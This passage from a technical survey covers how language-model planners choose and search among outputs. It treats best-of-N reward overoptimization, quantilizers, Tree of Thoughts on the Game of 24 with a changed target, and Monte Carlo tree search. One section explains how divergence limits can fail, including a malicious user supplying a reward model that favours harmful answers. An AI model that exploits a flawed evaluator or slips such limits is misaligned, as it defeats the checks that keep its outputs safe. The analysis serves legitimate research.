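The results so far describe how a reward model's errors spread as $N$ grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the damage to how rare good answers are in the prior. Their analysis uses two quantities, each for a fixed prompt. Let $\pi$ be the prior, $r^*$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model's estimate. The reward error is the average squared mistake on the base model's own outputs:

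$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

The coverage coefficient compares the prior with an ideal planner $\pi^*$ that gives good answers:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

If a share $p$ of the model's outputs meets a pass-or-fail goal, the ideal planner closest to the prior returns only those outputs, in their original proportions. Each is then $1/p$ times as probable as under the prior, so the coefficient $C = 1/p$ is high when the coverage $p$ is low.

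Regret is the ideal planner's average true reward minus the real planner's. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of selecting answers, and any coefficient from 16 up to the largest the prior allows, there is some true goal and some reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ for which

$$\text{regret} \geq \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's squared error is 0.0001, which looks small. For a goal that 1% of outputs meet, the coefficient is 100 and the bound is 0.025. For a goal that 0.01% of outputs meet, the coefficient is 10,000 and the bound is 0.25. The squared error is the same in both cases, but the guaranteed worst-case loss is ten times as large for the rarer goal.

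An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose two groups of answers each make up 1% of the model's outputs. One group deserves a score of 1 and the other 0.9, but the reward model gives both a score of 1. Its mean squared error is $0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001$. Because the scores are tied, the planner has to guess which group is better and loses about 0.05 on average. If each group instead makes up 0.01% of outputs, the same mean squared error allows an error of 1 on the bad group, because $0.0001 \times 1^2 = 0.0001$. Answers in that group can then be worthless and still get perfect scores, so the planner can lose 0.5 on average.

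A reward model can even have a low error when its scores don't depend on the goal. For the goal that one output in 10,000 meets, a model that scores every answer 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0001. A planner using it would choose at random and fail 99.99% of the time. A developer who swaps in a reward model for a rare goal and tests it on the proposer's ordinary outputs could therefore get an excellent test result for a useless evaluator. The test needs to include examples that meet the goal, even if somebody has to write them by hand.

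The theorem shows that a small average error is not guaranteed to be good enough for every goal. Its bound is a worst case and does not predict how a typical reward model will behave. A model with the same average error might cause no loss, for example if it only makes bad answers look slightly worse than they are. Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

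Adding the new goal to the proposer's prompt can reduce $C$, but it also changes the outputs over which the error is averaged, so the developer has to measure the error again.

### Choosing the number of samples

For best-of-N itself, Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret. For a pass-or-fail goal with rewards between 0 and 1, it is, apart from constant factors,

$$e^{-Np} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

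The exponential term approximates the chance that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The square-root term accounts for the reward model's errors and grows with $N$. Best-of-N returns any given answer with at most $N$ times its prior probability, so the average squared error on returned answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$.

With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and a goal that 1% of outputs meet, the expression is about 0.47 for 100 samples, 0.22 for 300 and 0.32 for 1,000, so the best number of samples is a few hundred. For the goal that 0.01% of outputs meet, the expression never falls below 1, so it gives no guarantee at any $N$. The planner may still do well on that goal, but only if the reward model's mistakes are harmless.

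Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each GSM8K problem with several small models, then simulated best-of-N by drawing from these pools. With OASST as the reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. At 8,192 samples, Mistral-7B got 12% fewer problems right than with a single sample, and Phi-3-Mini got 6% fewer.

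Accuracy did not fall with a larger reward model, ARMO-RM, and the same 8,192 samples raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 64% over its single-sample level. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of one model's answers to a representative problem, and ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. In that situation, adding samples is safe because the top-scoring answer in a large enough pool is always correct. Whether best-of-N degrades therefore depends on the highest scores, which a test of average accuracy hardly measures.

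Their remedy is an algorithm called inference-time pessimism. It avoids the fall by separating how many samples the planner draws from how strongly it trusts the scores. A setting $\beta$ controls the trust, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ over the pool equals 1.
3. Go through the answers in turn. Reject any that score below $\lambda$, and accept each of the others with probability $(\hat r - \lambda)/(R_{\max} - \lambda)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
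4. Return the first answer accepted.

The quantity in step 2 is roughly the ratio of each answer's new probability to its prior probability. Suppose every answer scores either 0 or 1, and $\beta = 0.05$. If 5% of the model's answers score 1, the algorithm always returns one of them. If 1% do, it returns one 21% of the time. If only one in 10,000 scores 1, it returns one 0.2% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change that rate. Best-of-N with 8,192 samples would return one 56% of the time.

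The algorithm almost never selects a rare answer with a high score. This works well if the answer is a mistake, but not if it is the only one that meets the goal. The developer can lower $\beta$ to reach rarer answers, but this also lets rare mistakes through. The algorithm can't separate the two because it uses only the scores and the prior.

With the right $\beta$, the algorithm's worst-case regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor and does not grow with $N$. In the GSM8K experiment, it turned Mistral-7B's 12% loss with OASST into a 4% gain. With ARMO-RM it gained 53%, less than the 64% from plain best-of-N, because caution reduces the gain when the scores are good. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each case but ran best-of-N at a fixed 8,192 samples. On many of the other combinations of task and model, the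 difference was not statistically significant.

Schweisthal and colleagues keep ordinary best-of-N and choose $N$ with a small amount of checked data. Their rule estimates the true benefit of each candidate $N$ and uses more than one sample only if the confidence interval for that benefit lies above zero. They tested it on Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where a single sample was best. Picking the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy made the planner worse in 73% of trials, and their rule cut this to 14%. Each trial used 3,973 problems with one checked answer per problem. So after a goal swap, someone still has to judge many answers against the new goal, even if the reward model does all the scoring when the planner runs.

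### Closeness to the prior as a safeguard

The prior has so far been an obstacle to new goals, but many researchers see it as a safeguard. If a model's ordinary outputs are mostly harmless, a planner that stays close to them should be mostly harmless too, even when its evaluator is badly wrong. Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence from a reference model as the consensus recipe against overoptimization.

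Jessica Taylor gave an early version of this idea in her 2016 work on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the very best. No output can then become more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was in the base distribution. If $c(y)$ is the harm done by output $y$, and is never negative, it follows that

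$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)]$$

The limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the scoring function. If one output in a million is disastrous and $q$ is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, even if the evaluator gives disasters its highest score. Best-of-N has the same limit with $N$ in place of $1/q$, so it offers less protection as $N$ grows. Regularized best-of-N (Jinnai et al., 2024) instead adds a term to each candidate's score that favours answers close to what the model usually produces. Inference-time pessimism is in the same family.

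This protection also makes a quantilizer less flexible. If 0.01% of outputs from the prior meet a goal, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ meets it at most 1% of the time, whether the goal is a disaster or a cure for a disease. It is therefore hard to give a quantilizer a new goal unless outputs that meet it are already fairly common in the prior.

It also fails if the prior contains harmful outputs. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose. With $q = 0.01$, the formula's upper bound on expected harm is twice the maximum possible harm, so it excludes nothing. If the reward model scores confident answers higher and the dangerous ones are the most confident, the whole top 1% can be dangerous, and the planner then returns a dangerous answer every time while staying within its limit.

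A malicious user could do the same deliberately by loading a reward model that scores harmful answers highly. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a set of 1,000 samples will include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. Returning harmful answers every time would take a divergence of only 6.9 nats, well within the roughly 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with 60,000 samples. They also note that a very small but well-targeted change to a model could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. Their reinforcement-learning experiments give another reason for doubt, because a penalty on divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true reward at a given divergence. They warn, however, that this result may depend on the training settings.

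Scale also weakens the protection. Under a one-in-10,000 limit on disasters, a service that returns a million answers a day could still produce 100 disasters daily. In a plan with many steps, the limits on each step multiply. If a planner quantilizes each of ten steps separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular ten-step plan can become ten billion times as probable as it was in the prior.

These failures follow from the arithmetic, but the experiments above measured maths accuracy and general answer quality rather than harm, so they do not show how often the failures would occur in practice. A developer could estimate the risk by sampling from the proposer and counting harmful outputs before adding selection, though the count would hold only for the prompts tested. Every limit in this family measures distance from the prior for the current prompt. If someone changes the goal by asking the proposer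 for a convincing scam, and it complies, the planner can return scams without moving away from that prior.

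## Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, and the same game with a new target

Best-of-N planners score only finished answers, so one wrong step near the start of a plan wastes everything the model writes after it. Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, also scores unfinished answers and continues only from the promising ones. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. Changing the target to 42 is a very simple way to change the goal, because the numbers and rules stay the same.

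### How the search works

In this system a thought is one step of a solution. In the Game of 24 it is a calculation that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts reduce four numbers to one. From 2, 3, 6 and 12, for example, the thought 2 × 12 = 24 leaves 3, 6 and 24. The numbers left at any point are the state of the search.

One model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, acts as both proposer and evaluator. The search runs as follows:

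1. A propose prompt asks the model for possible next steps from a state, and for the numbers each step would leave.
2. A value prompt asks whether those numbers can still reach 24. The model tries a few calculations and answers "sure", "likely" (in effect, "maybe") or "impossible".
3. The program turns these labels into scores and keeps the $b$ best states.
4. It repeats the process from the states it kept until only one number is left, then returns the best solution.

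Computer scientists call this breadth-first search, because the program examines all the surviving states at one depth before it goes deeper.

The model's verdicts vary, so the program samples each one several times. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) scored "sure" as 1, "likely" as 0.1 and "impossible" as 0.0001, and averaged three verdicts per state. A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts scores about 0.33, higher than the 0.1 for a state with three "likely" verdicts. The ranking therefore depends mostly on whether the model happens to find a solution during its trial calculations.

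The planner can only keep steps that the model proposes. *Forest-of-Thought* (2024), which describes a later planner built from several such trees, lists the first steps that a model proposed for 4, 5, 6 and 10. The model proposed eight of the 36 possible steps. One of the eight, 10 − 4 = 6, leads to a solution, since 6 × 5 − 6 = 24. Another, 4 × 6 = 24, looks like success but leaves 24, 5 and 10, which can't make 24.

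### GPT-4's scores and later results

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. With a single chain of thought per puzzle, it solved 4%. When it wrote 100 chains per puzzle, at least one was correct for 49% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts with $b = 5$ solved 74%.

If GPT-4 had a 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would have solved 98% of them. They solved only 49%, so its chance must have been far lower than 4% on many puzzles, which is the same long tail that Brown and colleagues found with repeated sampling. The comparison also understates the tree's advantage, because reaching 49% requires a perfect way to pick the right chain, whereas Tree of Thoughts had only GPT-4's own verdicts.

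These scores are now out of date. Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, tested five AI systems around New Year 2025, and they solved between 10% and 73% of 25 puzzles. The best, OpenAI's o1, was trained to reason at length before it answers, but it solved only 27% of a harder set of 25. On the 100 puzzles that were hardest for Tree of Thoughts, o1 solved 60, according to *PEA* (2025). So a reasoning model could solve many puzzles without an external search program, but it was still weak at trial and error. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what current ones can do.

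The game is trivial for a conventional program, which has only 3,888 sequences to check (36 possible first steps, then 18, then 6). The method in *PEA* generates all the valid expressions and tests each against the target, and it solved all 100 hard puzzles with every model tried. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) bans models from using code in its 24 puzzles, presumably for this reason. Giving a conventional program a new target means changing one number, and the program works just as well. This makes the game useful for studying goal swaps, because any difficulty with a new target comes from the language model and its prompts, not the task.

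### Every place the target appears

In Tree of Thoughts, the target appears in several places. The prompts in *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), which describes another planner tested on this game, show where. The instructions give 24 as the number to reach. The worked examples for the proposer end with steps such as 4 × 6 = 24 and 3 × 8 = 24. In the value prompt, the model judges whether the numbers can reach 24, and in another prompt it checks whether a finished answer uses each number once and equals 24.

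The evaluator's worked examples also depend on the target, even where the number isn't printed. The value prompt in *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's reasoning as it runs, labels 10 and 14 "sure" because they add to 24. It labels 1, 3 and 3 "impossible" because the most they can make is far below 24. With a target of 42, the first label would be wrong, but the second would still be right.

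Judging whether the remaining numbers are too big or too small lets the evaluator discard a state without trying every calculation, but this judgment must change with the target. For example, 2, 3 and 4 can make at most 24, so they can reach the original target but are too small for the new one.

Replacing every 24 in the prompts with 42 would therefore produce false examples, such as 4 × 6 = 42. Somebody has to write new examples and work out their labels again. The program that checks the final answer also needs the new target. Editing the prompts doesn't change the model's weights, and its training text probably contains many more solutions that end in 24 than in 42, because the Game of 24 is a popular puzzle that teachers use with children.

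Ni and colleagues made the target a blank to fill in, so they could use the same prompt for every target without rewriting the examples. They used Countdown, a version of the game in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. The examples in their value prompt cover many targets. One labels 25 and 18 "sure" for a target of 43, and another labels 90, 108 and 97 "impossible" for a target of 27 because they are all too big. The model therefore has to read the target in each puzzle to answer correctly.

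### The swap with 2, 3, 6 and 12

The table shows how a new target changes the correct verdict after four possible first steps from 2, 3, 6 and 12.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Can they make 42? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 12 = 24 | 3, 6, 24 | No | Yes: 24 + 3 × 6 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 6, 6, 12 | Yes: 6 + 6 + 12 | No |
| 2 + 12 = 14 | 3, 6, 14 | Yes: (14 − 6) × 3 | Yes: (6 − 3) × 14 |
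| 6 × 12 = 72 | 2, 3, 72 | No | No |

After 2 × 12 = 24, there are 108 ways to finish, of which none gives 24 and one gives 42. An accurate evaluator has to label this state "impossible" when the target is 24 and "sure" when it is 42. The labels are swapped in the second row.

Suppose a developer changes the target to 42 in the proposer's prompt but leaves it at 24 in the evaluator's. The evaluator discards 3, 6 and 24, which can make 42 but not 24. It keeps 3, 6 and 14, which can make either number. The proposer may then suggest 6 − 3 = 3, which leaves 3 and 14, one multiplication away from 42. The evaluator rejects that pair because it can't make 24. Few pairs can make both targets in one step, as 33 and 9 can, so the evaluator rejects almost every pair that could make 42. Sampling the evaluator three times and averaging doesn't help, because all three verdicts are correct for a target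 of 24.

Updating only the evaluator does less damage in this game. A first step such as 2 × 12 = 24 is natural for either target, and a list of eight proposals will include some that happen to help with 42. The proposals should become less useful near the end, where only a few steps can reach the target and the model's examples all end at 24.

The planner can be quite general when its prompts handle the target properly. Ni and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a small open model for mathematics, before any extra training. It solved 28% of the 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues had used and 25% of 1,000 Countdown puzzles with a range of targets. Without search, the model solved 6% of each set. Search therefore helped nearly as much with unfamiliar targets as with 24.

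The target isn't the only difference between the two sets of puzzles, though, since Countdown uses numbers up to 99. The result also depends on the search method. With Monte Carlo tree search, which completes each sequence of steps before scoring it, the same model solved 27% of the Game of 24 puzzles but only 10% of the Countdown ones.

### What step-wise evaluation saves

Suppose a plan has $T$ steps and the model proposes a correct one with probability $q$ each time. A whole sample is correct with probability $q^T$. A planner that samples whole plans and checks them at the end needs on average

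$$\frac{1}{q^T}$$

samples. If a perfect evaluator checks each step as it comes, the planner can redraw a bad step without starting again. It needs $1/q$ proposals for each step on average, or in total

$$\frac{T}{q}$$

With five steps and $q = 0.05$, sampling whole plans takes 3.2 million samples, while checking each step as it is sampled takes 100 single-step samples. The number of samples grows exponentially with plan length when whole plans are sampled, but only linearly when each step is checked.

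Selecting at each step also moves the planner much further from the model's prior than selecting among whole samples. Picking a one-in-20 step moves it about 3 nats, so five such steps move it about 15 nats, while picking the best of 100 whole samples moves it at most 3.6 nats. A planner with a good step evaluator can therefore reach goals that the model would almost never reach in a single attempt.

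The saving depends on each correct step being reasonably likely and on the evaluator recognising a correct step before the plan is finished. If the model never proposes a step the plan needs, the search fails however good the evaluator is. If the evaluator always passes a correct step but wrongly passes a bad one with probability $f$, errors accumulate from step to step. By the earlier formula for imperfect tests, with $q = 0.05$ and $f = 0.01$, the first step to pass is correct 84% of the time, but all five steps are correct only 42% of the time. With $f = 0.1$, the figures are 34% and 0.5%. Keeping several states at each depth helps, because a correct state can survive alongside bad ones that the evaluator has overrated. The search still fails if overrated states fill all the places.

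### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how tree search depends on the accuracy of the evaluator, which they call a discriminator. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short Python programs for school maths problems. They compared tree search with best-of-N sampling, which they call re-ranking, and with a method that repeatedly revises one answer.

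In the first experiment they simulated evaluators of known accuracy. A program compared each candidate's result with the correct one and calculated an accurate score $s$. The planner received $s$ with a chosen probability $\tau$, and $1 - s$ otherwise. Tree search did worse than both other methods whenever $\tau$ was 0.8 or less. At 0.9 its performance rose sharply and it began to beat them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

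Their version of tree search scores a new step by completing the program several times and taking the highest score. This probably explains part of its sensitivity to scoring errors. Suppose all five completions of a wrong step fail. At $\tau = 0.8$, the chance that at least one of them wrongly gets a perfect score is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Taking the highest of several noisy scores favours errors in the same way as best-of-N with a flawed reward model, and tree search does it at every step.

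The second experiment used real models as evaluators. Chen and colleagues showed each model a correct and an incorrect program and checked which one it scored higher. GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct program higher in 93.8% of the maths pairs, but in only about 76% of the database pairs. This measure differs from $\tau$, so the 90% threshold does not transfer exactly. Still, the same model was a good evaluator for maths and a mediocre one for database queries. A developer who switches a planner from maths to database queries may find that tree search is no longer worthwhile, even if the model still writes decent queries.

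Evidence from outside the model can partly correct this, and evaluators that also saw the results of running the programs were more accurate by up to 30.2 percentage points on database queries and 8.4 on maths. In full runs with language models as evaluators, tree search still did little better than best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo is old now, and newer models should judge better. The simulated threshold should stay relevant for longer because it doesn't depend on a particular evaluator, though a different proposer or task could change it.

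When Yao and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts on small crosswords, the evaluator was limited by GPT-4's training. GPT-4 judged whether each remaining clue could still have an answer, and the program abandoned any grid with a clue labelled "impossible". It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. In some correct grids, GPT-4 labelled a word "impossible", apparently because the word was rare or obsolete. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers switched off this pruning, the search reached the correct solutions to four puzzles, three of which it had missed before, but it returned only one of them as its answer. It also got fewer words right overall, so the imperfect evaluator was still better than none.

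The Game of 24 has milder cases. The examples in *interwhen* give the label "likely" both to 5, 7 and 8, which can't make 24, and to 5, 6 and 6, which can (5 × 6 − 6). A model that follows these examples will keep some dead ends and rank some solvable states below others. It may have learned enough solutions for a target as common as 24 to correct the ranking, but it has learned fewer for 42.

### Training on 24 and on other targets

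The experiments so far changed the goal of a model that had no special training on the game. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, trained models to make 24 and then asked them for 42. They trained three LLaMA models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 20 puzzles, with a reward of 100 for a correct solution and 0.001 for anything else. Their method, called a GFlowNet, trains a model to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, so the model should learn to give many different correct solutions instead of repeating one.

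Each model then had 20 attempts, without tree search, at each of 50 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The researchers ran the test with nine combinations of sampling settings. The table gives the average success rate over all nine, calculated from their results.

| Model | 24, before training | 24, after | 42, before training | 42, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
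| LLaMA 1B | 6% | 24% | 13% | 18% |
| LLaMA 3B | 17% | 34% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaMA 8B | 21% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Training raised the largest model's average from 21% to 35% on 24, while its average on the new target, 42, stayed at 35%. The improvement did not transfer, though both games need the same arithmetic. Training on one goal therefore added a skill specific to that goal without removing the general one.

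Training may have made the smaller models worse on 42 at low temperature. At the lowest temperature, where a model sticks to its most probable answers, the trained 1B and 3B models did worse than the untrained ones in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. At the highest temperature, the trained models did better in five of six. This would make sense if training had shifted their most probable answers towards 24 while leaving others likely enough to be sampled, as Wu and colleagues found with a different training method.

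None of this is strong evidence. With 50 problems, a success rate near 35% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences mean little. The models were also small and saw only 20 training puzzles. The problems with a target of 42 were easier because more sets of four numbers can make 42 than 24, so it is safer to compare scores before and after training within each game than to compare them across the two games.

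Ni and colleagues found much better transfer when they trained on many targets. They generated 500,000 Countdown puzzles with targets between 10 and 100, excluding 24 and the other test targets. Conventional search programs solved most of the puzzles, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on the solutions. The model then solved 37% of the Game of 24 puzzles in a single attempt, up from 6% before training. It solved 42% when the training method also made failed solutions less probable and the data included some of the model's own solutions. The same model solved only 28% when trained on its own correct solutions to the Game of 24.

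So training on many targets other than 24 worked better than training on 24 itself. Much of the difference must come from the quality and quantity of the solutions. The Countdown data contained over 600,000 correct solutions from the search programs, while the data for the Game of 24 came from 720 puzzles. The model solved only about 16% of the Game of 24 puzzles when it was trained on Countdown solutions it had written itself.

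The two studies differ in models, methods and amount of data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of varying the target. There is still good reason to expect an effect. A model trained only on puzzles with the target 24 can do well by learning which combinations make 24 and ignoring the number in the prompt. When the target changes from puzzle to puzzle, the model has to use that number to do well. Training on varied goals should therefore produce a model whose goal people can change by editing the prompt.

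Training can also damage the evaluator. Ni and colleagues trained their models only on solutions, which contain proposals but no evaluations. The learning rate sets how far each example moves the weights. At the rate used in the original training of Qwen2.5-Math, the model's success with search fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the model had become worse at judging unfinished states, which is necessary for search but not for single attempts. A much lower rate preserved more of the ability to search but improved single attempts less, and no trained model did well at both.

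A developer who trains a planner's model towards one goal could therefore lose the component that a new goal depends on, without noticing any decline in the model's ordinary answers. The trade-off is still tempting because the best trained model solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles in half a minute of computing time, while the untrained model using Tree of Thoughts took 90 minutes to solve 25%.

### Habits carried over from earlier puzzles

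A model can also pick up habits from its prompt without any change to its weights. In *MemTrapBench*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting earlier conversations before a new question. In one example, the earlier conversations contain Game of 24 puzzles solved with the four basic operations. The new puzzle is 4, 1, 1 and 1, and its rules also allow factorials. The four basic operations alone can't solve it, but 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and multiplying by the three ones leaves it at 24. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview found this solution when it saw the puzzle alone. With the earlier puzzles in its prompt, it kept trying the four basic operations and missed the solution.

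In another example, the numbers are 0, 2, 2 and 8. A model without the history used 0! = 1 to write 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24. With the history, the model wrote 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 = 24, which is false because the left side equals 32.

These puzzles belong to a group of 350 tests in which a strategy that worked before no longer suits the new question. Gemini's average score on the group fell from 71% with no history to 44% with the full history, and Qwen3-30B, an open model, fell from 63% to 51%. The group also includes other kinds of question, and a language model scored the answers on format, relevance and efficiency as well as correctness. The figures therefore reflect the general habit of reusing an earlier strategy, not the success rate on 24 puzzles.

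A second group of tests is closer to a goal swap, because the task itself changes. For example, the history might require every output to follow a strict template for a production system. The user then asks for one number as a quick local check, but the model returns the whole template. Gemini's score on this group fell from 87% to 47%. To test whether the length of the history caused the failures, Wang and colleagues replaced it in some of the tests with a history that had no misleading rules. The score was 94%, compared with 92% with no history and 31% with the original one, so the failures came from the old rules and not the extra text.

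The worked examples in a Tree of Thoughts prompt are a history of this kind. If a developer changes the target to 42 in the instructions but leaves a page of examples that end in 24, the model may follow the examples. It is safer to replace them, and to start each new goal without the record of the last one. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to watch for such traps, which raised Gemini's overall score with one memory system by 14.9 percentage points. They made the tests difficult and left out cues such as "ignore previous rules", so a planner whose prompt states the new target plainly would probably do better than the models did in these tests.

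## Monte Carlo tree search over a language model's outputs

Tree of Thoughts keeps only its best few states and permanently discards the rest. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree, records how well the plans through each branch have scored, and returns to a less-explored branch if the others score poorly. AlphaGo used MCTS to choose its moves. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to text, with a language model suggesting the next steps.

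### One pass through the tree

Each node in the tree is a state, such as a half-finished party plan, and each branch is an action that leads to another state. The program repeats four phases:

1. Selection: start at the root and follow one branch after another until reaching a leaf, which is a node with no children.
2. Expansion: ask the model for possible next actions from the leaf and add a child node for each.
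3. Simulation: continue quickly from one of the children to the end of the plan and score the result.
4. Backpropagation: go back up the path, updating the visit count and average score of every node on it.

Most of these planners select branches with a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In state $s$, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

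Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the plans that take action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The second term is large for actions with few tries, so one bad result doesn't rule an action out for good. The weight $w$ sets how much this term counts.

Suppose the program is planning a memorable party and has made four passes with $w = 1$. Three went through "book the village hall", with an average score of 0.6, and one went through "borrow a boat", which scored 0.5. UCT gives the hall $0.6 + \sqrt{\ln 4/3} = 1.28$ and the boat $0.5 + \sqrt{\ln 4/1} = 1.68$, so the program selects the boat. The model proposes two next steps, "hire a band" and "pack a supper". The program continues from "hire a band" to a finished plan, which scores 0.9. The boat now has two visits and an average of 0.7.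 On the next pass, UCT gives the boat 1.60 and the hall 1.33, so the program selects the boat again. If the finished plan had scored 0.1, the boat's average would have dropped to 0.3 and the program would have selected the hall.

The program returns an answer after a set number of passes. In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the program runs, for example, 50 to 200 passes and then picks whichever first action it visited most.

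These averages are valid for only one goal. The boat's average of 0.7 measures how memorable the plans were, so it is useless if the host now wants a cheap party. The program could keep the tree and rescore the finished plans, but the model proposed those plans for the old goal.

### One model as proposer, simulator and judge

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP). RAP prompts one language model to propose actions and, separately, to predict the state each action would lead to, so the model also serves as a world model, or simulator. Most of the scores also come from the model's probabilities and judgements. Because the whole search takes place in text, a plan that succeeds in the model's predictions can still fail in reality.

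Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging toy blocks into given stacks. LLaMA-33B, an early open model, solved 17% of the two-step problems, 2% of the four-step ones and none of the six-step ones when it wrote a single chain of thought. With 20 passes of RAP, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. The much stronger GPT-4, without search, solved 50%, 63% and 40%. In one problem, LLaMA-33B began by putting the orange block on the red one, which prevented it from meeting the goal's other condition. RAP made the same mistake in its first passes, then tried other orders and found a working plan.

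The gain on school maths problems was less impressive. RAP raised accuracy from 29% to 49%, but a majority vote over ten chains of thought reached 47%. Both models are now far out of date, so these results mainly show that in 2023 search could make a weak model outperform a stronger one.

RAP's score for a Blocksworld action has two parts. One grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. The other is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the action. Added up along a plan, these logarithms give the logarithm of the whole plan's probability:

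$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \log \pi(\text{plan})$$

The planner therefore maximizes progress towards the goal plus the plan's log-probability, so the prior is part of the objective. An action with a probability of 0.05 starts 2.5 points behind one with a probability of 0.6, because $\ln(0.6/0.05) \approx 2.5$, and must meet more conditions to make up the difference. Hao and colleagues add a very large reward for meeting all the conditions, so a complete plan outscores any incomplete one, however improbable it is. The prior mostly affects whether the search finds a complete plan.

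They also tested different combinations of reward terms on Blocksworld, including the model's own verdict on whether a step is correct:

| Reward terms | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Model's verdict only | 14% |
| Goal conditions only | 21% |
| Action likelihood only | 46% |
| Likelihood and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

The likelihood alone worked better than the count of goal conditions alone. A count is a poor guide when the next useful step, such as moving a block out of the way, doesn't meet any new condition. The likelihood also reflects the goal, because the model calculates it from a prompt that states the goal after four solved examples. The planner relied heavily on this likelihood, so it would probably do much worse on a goal whose solutions the model considers unlikely, even with a perfect count of the conditions.

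RAP's main set-up for maths combines the model's judgement of whether a sub-question is useful with the share of sampled answers that agree, though agreement also favours typical answers. It leaves out the action likelihood. When Hao and colleagues added the likelihood to the agreement score, accuracy after ten passes fell from 44.7% to 42.3%, a difference of seven problems in 300 that could be chance. They suggest that likelihood works better for short, fixed phrases such as "pick up the red block" than for free sentences, where unimportant wording affects the probability. For logic puzzles they used only the model's judgement.

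Changing the goal is easy within Blocksworld. The program takes the goal from the problem and inserts it into the likelihood prompt, the count of goal conditions and the stopping test. The prompt for predicting the next state doesn't contain the goal, so it needs no change. A different kind of goal, such as rebuilding a stack without ever lifting the red block, would need new scoring code. The likelihood term would still favour plans that resemble the four solved examples until someone replaced those too.

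### Feedback from a real environment

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) replaces the predicted states with real ones. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) had a model act in an environment such as a simulated online shop or a search tool for Wikipedia. The environment carries out each action the model proposes, returns the result, and scores the attempt at the end. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program adds the note to later prompts.

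The environment gives its verdict only at the end, so LATS needs another way to score unfinished attempts. It uses

$$V(s) = \lambda\, \mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{SC}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is a score from the model after it has seen the environment's response, and $\mathrm{SC}$ is higher if the model proposed the same action several times. Repetition is a rough measure of prior probability, so the prior enters the objective here as well. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mathrm{SC}$ is the share of five samples that propose an action. An action that appears once then needs a model score 0.6 higher than one that appears four times.

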